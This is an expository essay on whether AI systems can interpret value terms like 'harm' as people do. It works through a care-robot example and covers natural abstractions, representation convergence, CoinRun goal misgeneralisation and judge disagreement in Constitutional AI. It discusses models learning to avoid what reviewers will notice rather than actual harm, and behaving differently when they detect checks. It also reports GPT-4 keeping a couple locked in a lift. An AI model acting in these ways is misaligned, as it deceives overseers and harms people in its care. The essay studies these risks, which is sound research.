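| A | harm | not harm | harm | not harm |
| B, if being fooled doesn't matter | harm | not harm | not harm | not harm |
| B, if being fooled leaves her worse off | harm | not harm | not harm | harm |
| C, if she has no interest in not being fooled | harm | not harm | not harm | not harm |
| C, if she has that interest and hasn't consented | harm | not harm | not harm | harm |
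| All of them | harm | not harm | unsettled | unsettled |

This robot would ask about the voice, whereas one that only compared probabilities might have gone ahead. But someone has to choose the set. Excluding D still requires a prior or an explicit rule. Including A leaves the injection unsettled, although nearly everyone would say it was fine. A larger set prevents more mistakes but lets the robot do less without asking.

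The method also has an odd logical consequence. "Either the voice is harm or it isn't" is true on every reading, so it counts as settled, even though neither alternative is settled. And the set of readings can include only distinctions that someone, or the robot, has already drawn, so agreement among them may show only that nobody has imagined the case on which they would differ. Before anyone wondered whether being fooled matters, the list would have contained a single version of B and a single version of C. If both had happened to allow the voice, the robot would have found it harmless on every reading.

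The robot could instead use a range of probabilities. It would keep its weights of 8, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, but leave open how the shares of B and C divide between their more precise versions. Its probability that the voice is harm would then lie anywhere between 0 and 3/11, or about 27%. Giving a range is more candid than giving a single number, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do. If the robot assumes the worst, it becomes the cautious machine that refused nearly everything. If it allows every possible division, ordinary evidence never narrows the range of divisions, because some starting point is always extreme enough to outweigh the evidence. The company also can't tell from a wide range whether the robot lacks evidence or the question has no answer.

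The company could also keep a record of its decisions and treat them as precedents. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, in which a court ranks reasons through its rulings. Suppose a court decides that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because its danger to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. The court must then prohibit a motorised scooter that is dangerous for the same reason, and it must allow a child's tricycle. It can decide either way about an ambulance, because no earlier ruling involved weighing an emergency. The court's freedom to decide directly represents a missing answer, and each new ruling reduces that freedom.

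If the company ruled that the robot must not use the husband's voice, because it is more important not to fool the patient than to calm her, the ruling would also cover her dead sister's voice. It wouldn't stop the robot from playing a recording that she knows is a recording. The disadvantage is that a hasty early ruling constrains later ones, and what a ruling covers depends heavily on how people describe their reasons. Heydari and Leowald expect the undecided area to shrink as precedents accumulate. That may happen where the reasons are familiar, but if Waismann was right, new reasons will keep turning up.

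Catala is a programming language for writing statutes as code. It returns a "conflict" error when more than one exception supplies an answer, and an "empty" error when no exception applies and the general rule's condition isn't met. These errors reveal conflicts and gaps in rules already written down. They probably wouldn't reveal that "harm" itself is unclear, because whoever enters the facts may already have classified the voice as harmless.

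None of these methods removes the need to act. As Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a judge can't refuse to decide a case because the law is unclear. The robot could telephone the company, but it is nine in the evening, the patient is calling for her husband, and keeping quiet while it waits may distress her further. The company could choose a provisional rule for unsettled cases in advance, such as having the robot comfort her in its own voice until someone answers.

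## Do trained systems form the same categories as people?

The robot can telephone about the husband's voice only if it notices that the company would want to decide the matter. To notice this, it has to treat the voice as more like a lie than like the radio, without being told to. A toddler can make this kind of judgment because she groups things much as the adults around her do. If training leads AI systems to group things as people do, it would supply a naturalness prior, and engineers might not have to write one.

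This hope conflates three claims: that the system has a category close to what people mean by "harm", that it can apply the category to new cases, and that training makes avoiding harm its goal. The third can be false even when the first two are true, since a fraudster who preys on the elderly understands very well what harms them but does not aim to avoid it.

### Why different learners might agree

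The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learners will settle on roughly the same high-level categories because the structure of the world makes those categories useful. A litre of water in a kettle contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but anyone who wants to know whether it will scald can ignore them and track the temperature. The details of each molecule's motion are soon lost, so they don't help to predict anything further away. A person and a robot would both do well to track temperature, even if they wanted the water for different purposes.

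The idea that trained systems form the same categories as people is a prediction about what learners learn, so experiments can count against it, whereas reference magnetism was a claim about what words mean. Some everyday evidence supports the prediction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already narrowed down what a word might stand for. This may not carry over to robots, because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them and robots don't.

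### Two batches of coin tosses

Wentworth and Lorell work out when one learner can be sure that another learner's concepts contain its own. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent is *natural* over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
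- *Redundancy*: we can recover the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose we draw a coin from a box where half the coins land heads 30% of the time and half 70%. We toss it 100 times, then 100 times more. If the first batch has 68 heads, we expect about 70 in the second. But if we already knew it was a 70% coin, we would expect 70 whatever happened in the first batch, so the type of coin mediates between the batches. The type is also redundant, because we can guess it from either batch alone. If we guess "70%" when more than half the tosses are heads and "30%" otherwise, we will be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

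The result depends on treating each batch as one part. If X₁ and X₂ were single tosses, guessing the coin from one of them would be wrong 30% of the time. We would start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin and still have 0.88 bits after seeing the toss, so redundancy would fail badly.

Suppose the company and the robot make the same predictions about the two batches, and each has its own latent that fully explains the connection between the batches. If the company's latent is natural, the robot's latent determines it, whatever the robot's latent is. This is because the robot's latent must contain everything the batches have in common, including the type of coin.

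Only natural latents come with this guarantee. The robot could use either batch as its latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection between the two. The company's latent therefore has to be recoverable from each batch, which is the redundancy condition. A natural latent is also the smallest latent that accounts for the connection. In the example in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, someone rolls a biased die 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and the bias is the smallest summary of what one set of rolls reveals about the other.

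The proofs allow for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and the question is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 tosses. Someone who sees only a second batch from the same coin has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has an average uncertainty of at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

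### What the theorem leaves open

This guarantee is limited. If the robot's latent is the complete record of the first batch, the latent contains the type of coin, but the robot may have no category for it. Wentworth and Lorell say that convergence was not their main question, and they offer only informal reasons to expect it: a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that works, and a system that can't rely on any single observation will tend to track what many of them reveal.

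Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on the hypothesis in 2023 and found several gaps. One was that his results concerned how much information one variable carries about another, not how hard that information is to extract. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though their output still contains all the information in the original.

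They also objected that the results depend on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always both on the left or both on the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But physicists can describe the pair equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy can disappear in that description. Another objection was that some theorems held only at infinite distance. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy.

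Wentworth accepted the objections about extraction and infinite distance. He responded to the objection about the choice of parts by arguing that the local structure of cause and effect gives us a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. His critics remained tentatively sceptical because physicists routinely use the centre of mass. The 2025 theorems address the objection about infinite distance by giving error bounds for finite cases. They still measure information rather than the effort of extracting it, and they assume that the two learners agree on some way of dividing up what they observe.

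The theorems also cannot exclude reading D. If each of two variables can be worked out from the other, either both are natural latents or neither is. Suppose the answers to "did the robot injure her, and what is the date?" form a natural latent. The answers to "did the robot harm her (on reading D), and what is the date?" contain the same information, so they form one too. Goodman's point about green and grue applies here too.

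There may be no natural latent for some of what the company cares about. The temperature of bathwater is close to an ideal example of one, because a thermometer gives nearly the same reading at either end of the bath. But if the patient agrees to the voice in the afternoon and is frightened by it in the evening, the two observations don't give the same answer about consent, so redundancy fails. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the robot can express what the company means by consent.

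### Caring about things in one's own picture of the world

Wentworth also described what he called the *pointers problem*. People value things in their own picture of the world, such as friendship or health, and a learner has to find the matching variables in its own picture, if there are any. *The Pointers Problem*, a later discussion of his idea, uses the example of depression. We talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is only a set of symptoms that reinforce each other.

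Suppose the company tells the robot to keep the patient from becoming depressed. The robot tracks her sleep, appetite and mood, and the links between them, in great detail, but has no variable for depression. It could aim to make the company believe she is well, which would be a disaster. It could adopt the company's cruder model, but would then lose the detail in its own. It could look for the best translation between the two models, but there might be no good one.

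*The Pointers Problem* suggests that an AI should use models that track what people care about, as judged by people's own standards. We already trust a good psychiatrist to judge how depressed we are better than we can. The founder could judge the robot the same way, as long as she has some idea of what would count as tracking depression well.

Sometimes people don't have such standards. Imagine someone whose whole morality rests on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy, and who then learns that ghosts don't exist. She might keep her rules against lying and murder without the explanation, keep only some of them, or drop them all. Even a learner with a perfect model of the world, which would contain no ghosts, couldn't infer from it which of these she ought to do. If nothing about her settles the question either, the answer is indeterminate, and a better match between the two sets of variables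 won't change that.

### Do independently trained models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that more capable models represent the world more similarly, even if one has learned from text and another from images. A model's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally for that input.

To test this, researchers can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, and compare which items each model treats as similar. One measure is neighbour overlap. If the three nearest neighbours of the kettle are the teapot, saucepan and jug in one model and the teapot, saucepan and cup in the other, the overlap is two out of three. Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities.

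*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for some convergence between models as overwhelming, and extends it to the human brain. But it adds that capability and similarity are linked on only one of the two measures, neighbour overlap, and that there is no agreement on what the models are converging to.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks also get higher similarity scores just because they are large. The paper corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, which show how much similarity would arise by chance. Most of the convergence in overall patterns then disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how close they were.

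Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed the overall convergence. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, and correcting that maximum can have this effect. They conclude that the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about which items are related from agreement about distances, which earlier measures had mixed together. It finds that models agree much more about which items are related, both locally and overall, than about distances.

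Other results weaken the case that similar representations imply shared categories. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their average similarity, measured by centred kernel alignment, was 0.612, while the average for untrained networks with random weights was 0.864. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' architecture. Trained models were also most alike on hard problems where their reasoning failed, and most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision.

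*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that part of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, because the scores don't show what any representation is about. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the answer also depends on what counts as "the same" representation. If we can stretch and skew one model's representations before comparing them, the test can become trivial. With 100 items and 1,000 numbers for each, some linear map will usually match one model's representations exactly to the other's, even if the two have nothing in common. If we instead require identical distances between representations, models of different sizes will generally fail the test.

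The best evidence for convergence partly answers these objections. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly match between language and vision models after a single rotation, which the researchers fitted on only some of the words. A rotation can't stretch or skew anything, so this is a much stricter test. The researchers then took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both text and images. The second model then reported the word's object in that region and nowhere else, so the shared structure affects what the models do.

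The agreement between text and image models is limited, however. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it still grows with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that it remains well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. Most of this work also concerns things that a photograph can show and nearly everyone recognizes, such as a kettle, whereas a setback to the patient's interests can't be photographed.

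### From a value's name to a concrete case

A model might have learned how the word "courage" is used in sentences without being able to recognise courage in a story. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in six open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using ten values that included courage, equality, curiosity and rest.

For each value, the researchers collected 800 short passages, half about the value in general terms and half about something else. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates these scores from the model's internal activity, and applied it to stories about particular events. One story shows curiosity without using the word: children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, probes gave higher scores to stories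 about their own value than to stories about the others. The probes showed the same pattern on the reasoning behind decisions.

This could still have been a by-product that the models never used. To check, the researchers pushed a model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found. The model became more likely to judge that an event involved the value and to choose the action that expressed it. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect.

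The same push had no significant effect on judgements about the general passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. But a difference between the tests may fully explain this result. The models were already nearly certain about the general passages, which left little room to shift their judgements, whereas the researchers had removed the most clear-cut events and decisions from the other tests.

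So these models connect a value's general description to particular cases. It is less clear whose category they apply. GPT-4o wrote much of the material and did the scoring, and three other language models checked the stories. People would probably agree about the diary. But the study doesn't include harm, and its stories weren't designed to separate rival accounts of a value in the way that the patient's money separates B from C.

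### The agent that ran past the coin

In *goal misgeneralisation*, which Langosco and colleagues defined in a 2022 paper, a system remains capable in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal its designers intended. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) recounts that this requires either training that is not varied enough or a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later.

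The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. On test levels, where the coin could be elsewhere, it got the coin 59.13% of the time, barely more often than a baseline agent (55.50%). It would run towards the right, straight past the coin, and it picked up most of the coins it did get along the way.

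Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from Bayesian statistics to explain why training might favour the wrong solution. After n examples, the learner prefers whichever solution has the lower value of

n × loss + λ × log n,

leaving out smaller terms. The loss is the solution's average error, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple but misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended one, and a λ that is 20 lower (the numbers are invented).

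| Examples | Cost of its extra errors | Saving from its simplicity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | the misaligned one |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | the intended one |

More data solves the problem in this case. But if the coin is always on the right, an agent that runs right does as well in training as one that seeks the coin. The penalty in the second column is then zero however many levels there are, while the saving keeps growing. The result applies to ideal Bayesian learners, which ordinary training only resembles, but it suggests why a huge number of similar levels didn't help.

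Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that the CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never had the category "coin", and CoinRun isn't an example of a system that had the right category but the wrong goal.

They discovered this while trying to get the agent to ask a mentor for help. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. This is a problem for a robot that is supposed to telephone when a case is unclear. If nothing inside the robot distinguishes a letter from any other piece of paper, it won't detect that showing the patient's letter to a neighbour is an unclear case.

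Other attempted fixes change the training. In *CoinRun*, the agent keeps learning in the new levels without reward information, and the paper reports that it then generalised correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* adds feedback from a language model, which already has a concept of a coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) aims to limit how far the agent can fall short of the best possible score on any level. It also checks that an agent that does badly is pursuing a substitute goal rather than acting incompetently. In one of its games, the agent needs keys to open chests. The levels that distinguish opening chests from collecting keys have at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys there is probably pursuing keys for their own sake.

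### Does human text supply human goals?

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which was trained from scratch on a single kind of reward, a language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. This is the strongest reason to hope that it forms the same categories as people. To predict what nurses, judges and worried daughters will write next, a model has to keep track of what they would call harm. If the robot is built on such a model, the company's words "avoid harm" can pick out a category it already has, much as a new word does for a toddler.

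This would deal with reading D better than the theorems on natural latents could. Almost nobody outside philosophy writes as if "harm" changed its meaning on a certain date, so a model that predicts people well will give D hardly any weight. But people do write as if "harm" meant bodily injury, being worse off, or a setback without consent. A good predictor of human text therefore needs A, B and C, and some sense of who uses which. Its prior over readings would be human-like, but the most common reading might not be the one the company meant.

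A system can share a category with people without having it as a goal. Systems and people are pushed towards the same categories because they have to predict the same world, but a system's goals depend on what earns reward in training. According to an argument from January 2026, niceness is neither the best way to earn reward nor a uniquely simple goal.

Suppose reviewers watch recordings of the robot and give low ratings to harmful actions. They misjudge 20 of 1,000 actions, perhaps because the robot had its back to the camera. The rule "avoid harm" predicts 980 of the ratings correctly. The rule "avoid what the reviewer will think is harm" predicts all 1,000, and it is about as simple, at least for a system that already keeps track of what people believe. If the learner allows a 5% chance that any rating is a random slip, each wrong prediction divides the odds of "avoid harm" relative to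 the other rule by 19. After 20 wrong predictions, "avoid harm" would need a description 85 bits shorter than the other rule's to be equally probable.

Learning from human text makes this problem worse in one respect. A model that understands people well has a category for what a reviewer will notice as well as one for harm, so it can represent the rival rule with very little added complexity. More careful reviewers would help only if they catch the mistakes that the model can predict.

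However, the argument is about a system that learns what to value from ratings alone, with no human-like starting point. Current language models begin by imitating human reasoning, and later training modifies that. People who avoid harm mostly do so even when nobody is looking, and a model that starts by imitating them may keep the habit if the ratings seldom penalize it. This probably helps explain why current models are mostly nice. Developers are using more reward-based training, and nobody knows how much it would take to remove the habit.

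The company could test for the difference by staging cases in which it knows the reviewers will be wrong. If the robot keeps the letter private even when its back is to the camera, that is some evidence that it is avoiding harm and not just a bad rating, unless it has worked out that someone is checking.

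## Do language models apply the same value terms alike?

Developers often have a language model, instead of people, rate the robot in training against a list of written principles. The robot then learns those principles as the model applies them.

Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this method, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly drawn principle, and the model revises the answer. Developers then train a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge picks the answer in each pair that better follows a randomly drawn principle. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers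 like those the judge picked.

Suppose the company trains its robot in the second way, using the principle "minimise harm". In one recording the robot shows the patient's letter to a neighbour, and in another it leaves the letter in a drawer. A judge that counts only physical harm has no reason to prefer either recording, but one that also counts damage to reputation will always pick the recording where the letter stays in the drawer. He and colleagues use the same principle as an example, and add that a single model might switch unpredictably between the two readings.

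They also had GPT-4 play a lift operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, so GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift. It acknowledged that imprisonment could also count as harm but judged the virus worse. Sixteen hours later, one of the couple was in tears and GPT-4 still kept the doors closed. The researchers report that it eventually let them out.

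### Five judges and 56 rules

To find out how much judges differ, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and reworded each as a rule. They drew the scenarios from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The judges were five models that anyone can download: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma, and Llama 3.3. Each judge read a conversation and answered yes or no to whether the response complied with one rule.

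The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes. If a share p of the judges say yes, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A unanimous vote scores 0 and a 4–1 split scores 0.72. For a 3–2 split, p is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97.

On 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the scenarios. They split most often, in 94% of scenarios, on a rule that the response must clearly recognise a right to equality and protection from discrimination. They split in 86% of scenarios on a rule that the response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but in only 24% on a rule about opposing torture, slavery and cruelty.

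The judges weren't guessing, although they disagreed on the equality rule about as much as five coin tosses would. Five tosses would also fail to match 94% of the time, since all five agree in only 2 of 32 possible outcomes, and their average entropy would be 0.83, compared with the panel's average of 0.81. In a separate test, the researchers told one of the Qwen models to interpret the rule in 12 different ways, and its verdicts hardly changed. That model, at least, seems to have had a settled view of what the rule required, and the other judges often had a different one.

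Much of this disagreement may have little to do with equality. Most people who talk to a chatbot want help with an email or a recipe. Two judges who agree completely about what equality is could still disagree about whether a chatbot that supplies a recipe has clearly recognised a right to equality. One could say no because the response never mentions the subject, and the other could say yes because it denies nobody's rights. As He and colleagues point out, Constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a principle applies to the case at hand.

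Among the most disputed rules, one of the closest to the robot's instruction requires a response to be harmless, helpful and honest. Its average entropy was 0.40. Each scenario on which the judges split has an entropy of either 0.72 or 0.97, so they split on between 41% and 55% of the scenarios. This doesn't show how often they disagreed about harm, because they could have split over whether a response was helpful or honest.

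The researchers also tested whether each judge read the rules narrowly or broadly. A narrow reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, while a broad one follows the purpose even when it departs from the words. They kept the scenarios in which instructions to read narrowly and to read broadly produced opposite verdicts, then checked which verdict the judge gave without any instruction. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average.

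But most of them leaned toward a narrow reading of a rule against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm". The list may be the reason, because after three kinds of offensive speech, "other forms of harm" suggests more offensive speech, not sending away a patient's savings. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the result may rest on few cases, since one of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts on this rule under every interpretation. If the explanation is right, a company that adds examples to "avoid harm" could make its judges overlook harms that don't resemble the examples.

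### Telling the judges how to interpret

Courts interpret statutes using rules of thumb called *canons*. He and colleagues turned several of these into instructions for the judges. Together with the narrow and broad readings, these made 12 strategies. Under negative implication, for example, a judge treats anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. Under surplus meaning, the judge assumes that every word adds something, and under harmonisation, the judge looks for a reading on which all parts of a rule are compatible.

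They tried all 12 on the five rules that had divided the judges most, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average entropy.

| The response must... | No guidance | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
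| assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, harmonisation) |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonisation) |

Guidance usually reduced disagreement, but no strategy was best for every rule, and a lot of disagreement remained. Some strategies also divided judges who had previously agreed. On the rule about humanity's benefit, surplus meaning was the only strategy that removed more disagreement than it created.

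Allowing fewer interpretations can increase entropy, although the researchers suggest it can't. Suppose four of five interpreters say yes and one says no, and a new restriction excludes three of those who say yes. One yes and one no remain, and the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit.

These five rules had the most room for improvement, so the gains might be smaller on other rules. The judges were also mid-sized models, much less capable than the best models of 2026, and stronger models might agree more.

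More agreement wouldn't make the judges right. If the company told them all to count only bodily injury as harm, they would probably agree that showing the letter is harmless. But the founder meant C, so the unanimous panel would train her robot to do what she had tried to forbid. In the brochure company's case, though, if nothing settles whether a gift of money is harm, a split panel may reflect that uncertainty better than a unanimous one.

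### Rewriting the rules

Legislatures and agencies also amend rules that cause trouble. He and colleagues imitated this with five different rules, and replaced the earlier interpreters with a single Qwen model that followed each of the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, it wrote ten candidates per round and a program kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text.

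The best rewrites (shortened here) nearly eliminated disagreement on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original: the response must... | Entropy | Rewrite: the response must... | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.27 | not promote or condone them | 0.03 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.35 | not infringe on them | 0.10 |
| respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.32 | contain nothing that violates it | 0.05 |
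| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.41 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.03 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.34 | prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.02 |

The first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. A recipe does nothing to discourage torture, but it doesn't condone torture either, so interpreters who disagreed about how the original rule applied to it can agree about the rewritten one. The new wording settles how to judge text that doesn't mention the subject, but not what counts as cruelty.

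The change can matter a great deal outside chat. "Protect the patient from harm" and "do not harm the patient" differ in the same way, and a robot that watches the patient choke and does nothing has broken only the first rule. Seven people assessed whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Most thought the rewritten torture rule did, but their scores show that at least one thought its meaning had changed significantly.

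The other method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting positive behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but six of the seven people said the rule's meaning had changed, and the seventh was unsure.

He and colleagues conclude that a person should review the final wording, and they accept that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule keeps its intended meaning. Entropy can't be used to tell whether the meaning has changed, because a rule that every response obviously breaks also has zero entropy.

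### A longer rulebook

Most of these rules were one sentence long, and a more detailed document might leave less to the judge's discretion. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contains general principles and specific rules with examples. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2025 version.

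Researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models' answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 requests.

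This doesn't show that the models understood the values differently. Two models might agree that the shoplifting story could do harm and still disagree about whether creative freedom matters more, and even a perfect definition of "harm" might not settle that disagreement.

The researchers then asked three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. In a random sample, most of the judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of requests. Where the five models had disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Spec contradicts itself, since one of five very different answers should usually be acceptable if the rules are consistent. They give examples in which helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume that users have good intentions. But all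 five models could also have answered badly, so each case needs checking.

The judges themselves provide a more direct test of whether models apply the same words alike. They assessed 5,000 answers and any two of them agreed about 72% of the time. That sounds high, but on average they found problems in 40% of the answers, and judges who did so at random would agree 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

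(0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

A kappa of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The researchers checked disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. The judge o3 passed the response because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet ruled that omitting two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. Both judges had the facts, but the Model Spec didn't specify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. The same question would arise if the company told the robot to be honest and it kept quiet about the patient's husband.

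These requests were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often judges disagree about ordinary ones, but they do show that a long document can leave a lot open to interpretation even when models from leading laboratories read it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes that whoever or whatever ranks the answers during training therefore has substantial discretion over which principle takes priority.

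It would help to know whether people disagree less, and research on legal language offers a partial comparison. In one American case, the court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered putting a trampoline into the ground, and a judge consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, summarise recent experiments on questions like this. The most advanced models they cover are less easily swayed by the wording of a question than smaller ones, and their answers correlate to some extent with people's. But they still sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think a model might be more useful for arguing both sides so that a human judge can assess the arguments. A care robot could present both sides in this way when it telephones the company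 about the husband's voice.

### Borrowing from the law

Courts have dealt with unclear instructions for centuries without making everyone agree on what words mean. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that developers should teach AI systems to interpret requests as the law interprets contracts and instructions to agents.

Courts read words by their ordinary meaning in context, and fill gaps with default rules and an implied requirement to be reasonable. A robot ordered to move boxes should go round a vase even if nobody mentioned vases. It should also keep the patient's letters private, because any reasonable carer would. This method suits the company with the brochure particularly well, because a default rule supplies an answer that the parties never considered, so nobody has to claim that they intended it.

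Whether to send the money is harder to decide. According to Boeglin, an agent should generally follow the express instructions of the person it acts for rather than its own view of her best interests, unless her capacity is diminished. That would favour sending the money if the robot acts for the patient and she is thinking clearly. If it acts for the company, her request doesn't come from the party it acts for. The law therefore has to establish whom the robot works for before it can be used to interpret "harm".

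Custom probably won't settle the question of the husband's voice, since carers have never been able to copy a voice. For cases the law doesn't settle, Boeglin lists several options, which are to look for moral principles behind the law, apply an ethical theory, or leave the decision to a person. Agency law already points towards the last option when instructions are unclear, because an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations is ordinarily not authorised to act without asking.

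Boeglin also argues that lawyers agree about what is legal far more than people agree about what is ethical, and notes that appeal courts uphold over 90% of decisions by American federal trial courts. That figure probably overstates how often judges would agree independently, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions. The figure still fits the idea that the law gets much of its consistency from institutions. When two courts disagree about a word, a higher court can choose one reading and bind them both, but the five judges in the experiment had no higher body to do this.

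Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), puts more weight on decided cases. He proposes that members of the public choose general principles and then rule on sample cases, including difficult ones. Their rulings would show a model how to apply the principles. People who start from different principles could still agree on a ruling, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorised agreement*.

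Such agreements settle individual cases but not the meaning of a word. Suppose one member of a panel accepts reading B and another accepts C. Both will rule that showing the letter to a neighbour is harm, and the robot can learn from that ruling. But it can't learn from the ruling what to do about the money, on which B and C disagree. If the panel must also agree on its reasons, its rulings will cover more cases but will be harder to reach.

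Caputo discusses the objection that analogies fail exactly when we need them, since a judge can pick whichever comparison she likes. Sunstein replies that general principles are worse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will, and Sunstein blames the reasoning on a very general principle about public welfare that the court never tested against more specific ones. That is a good reason to distrust such principles, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether the voice is more like an old recording or a telephone fraud. Sunstein later accepted that choosing between analogies requires some theory.

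Precedents also give power to whoever selects the cases and words the rulings, and canons to whoever chooses the canon. Schneider and Anastasopoulos report the criticism that the principles judges use to find ordinary meaning are flexible enough to support any outcome. The experiments with 12 strategies give this criticism some support, because changing the strategy often changed the verdict while the rule and the conversation stayed the same.

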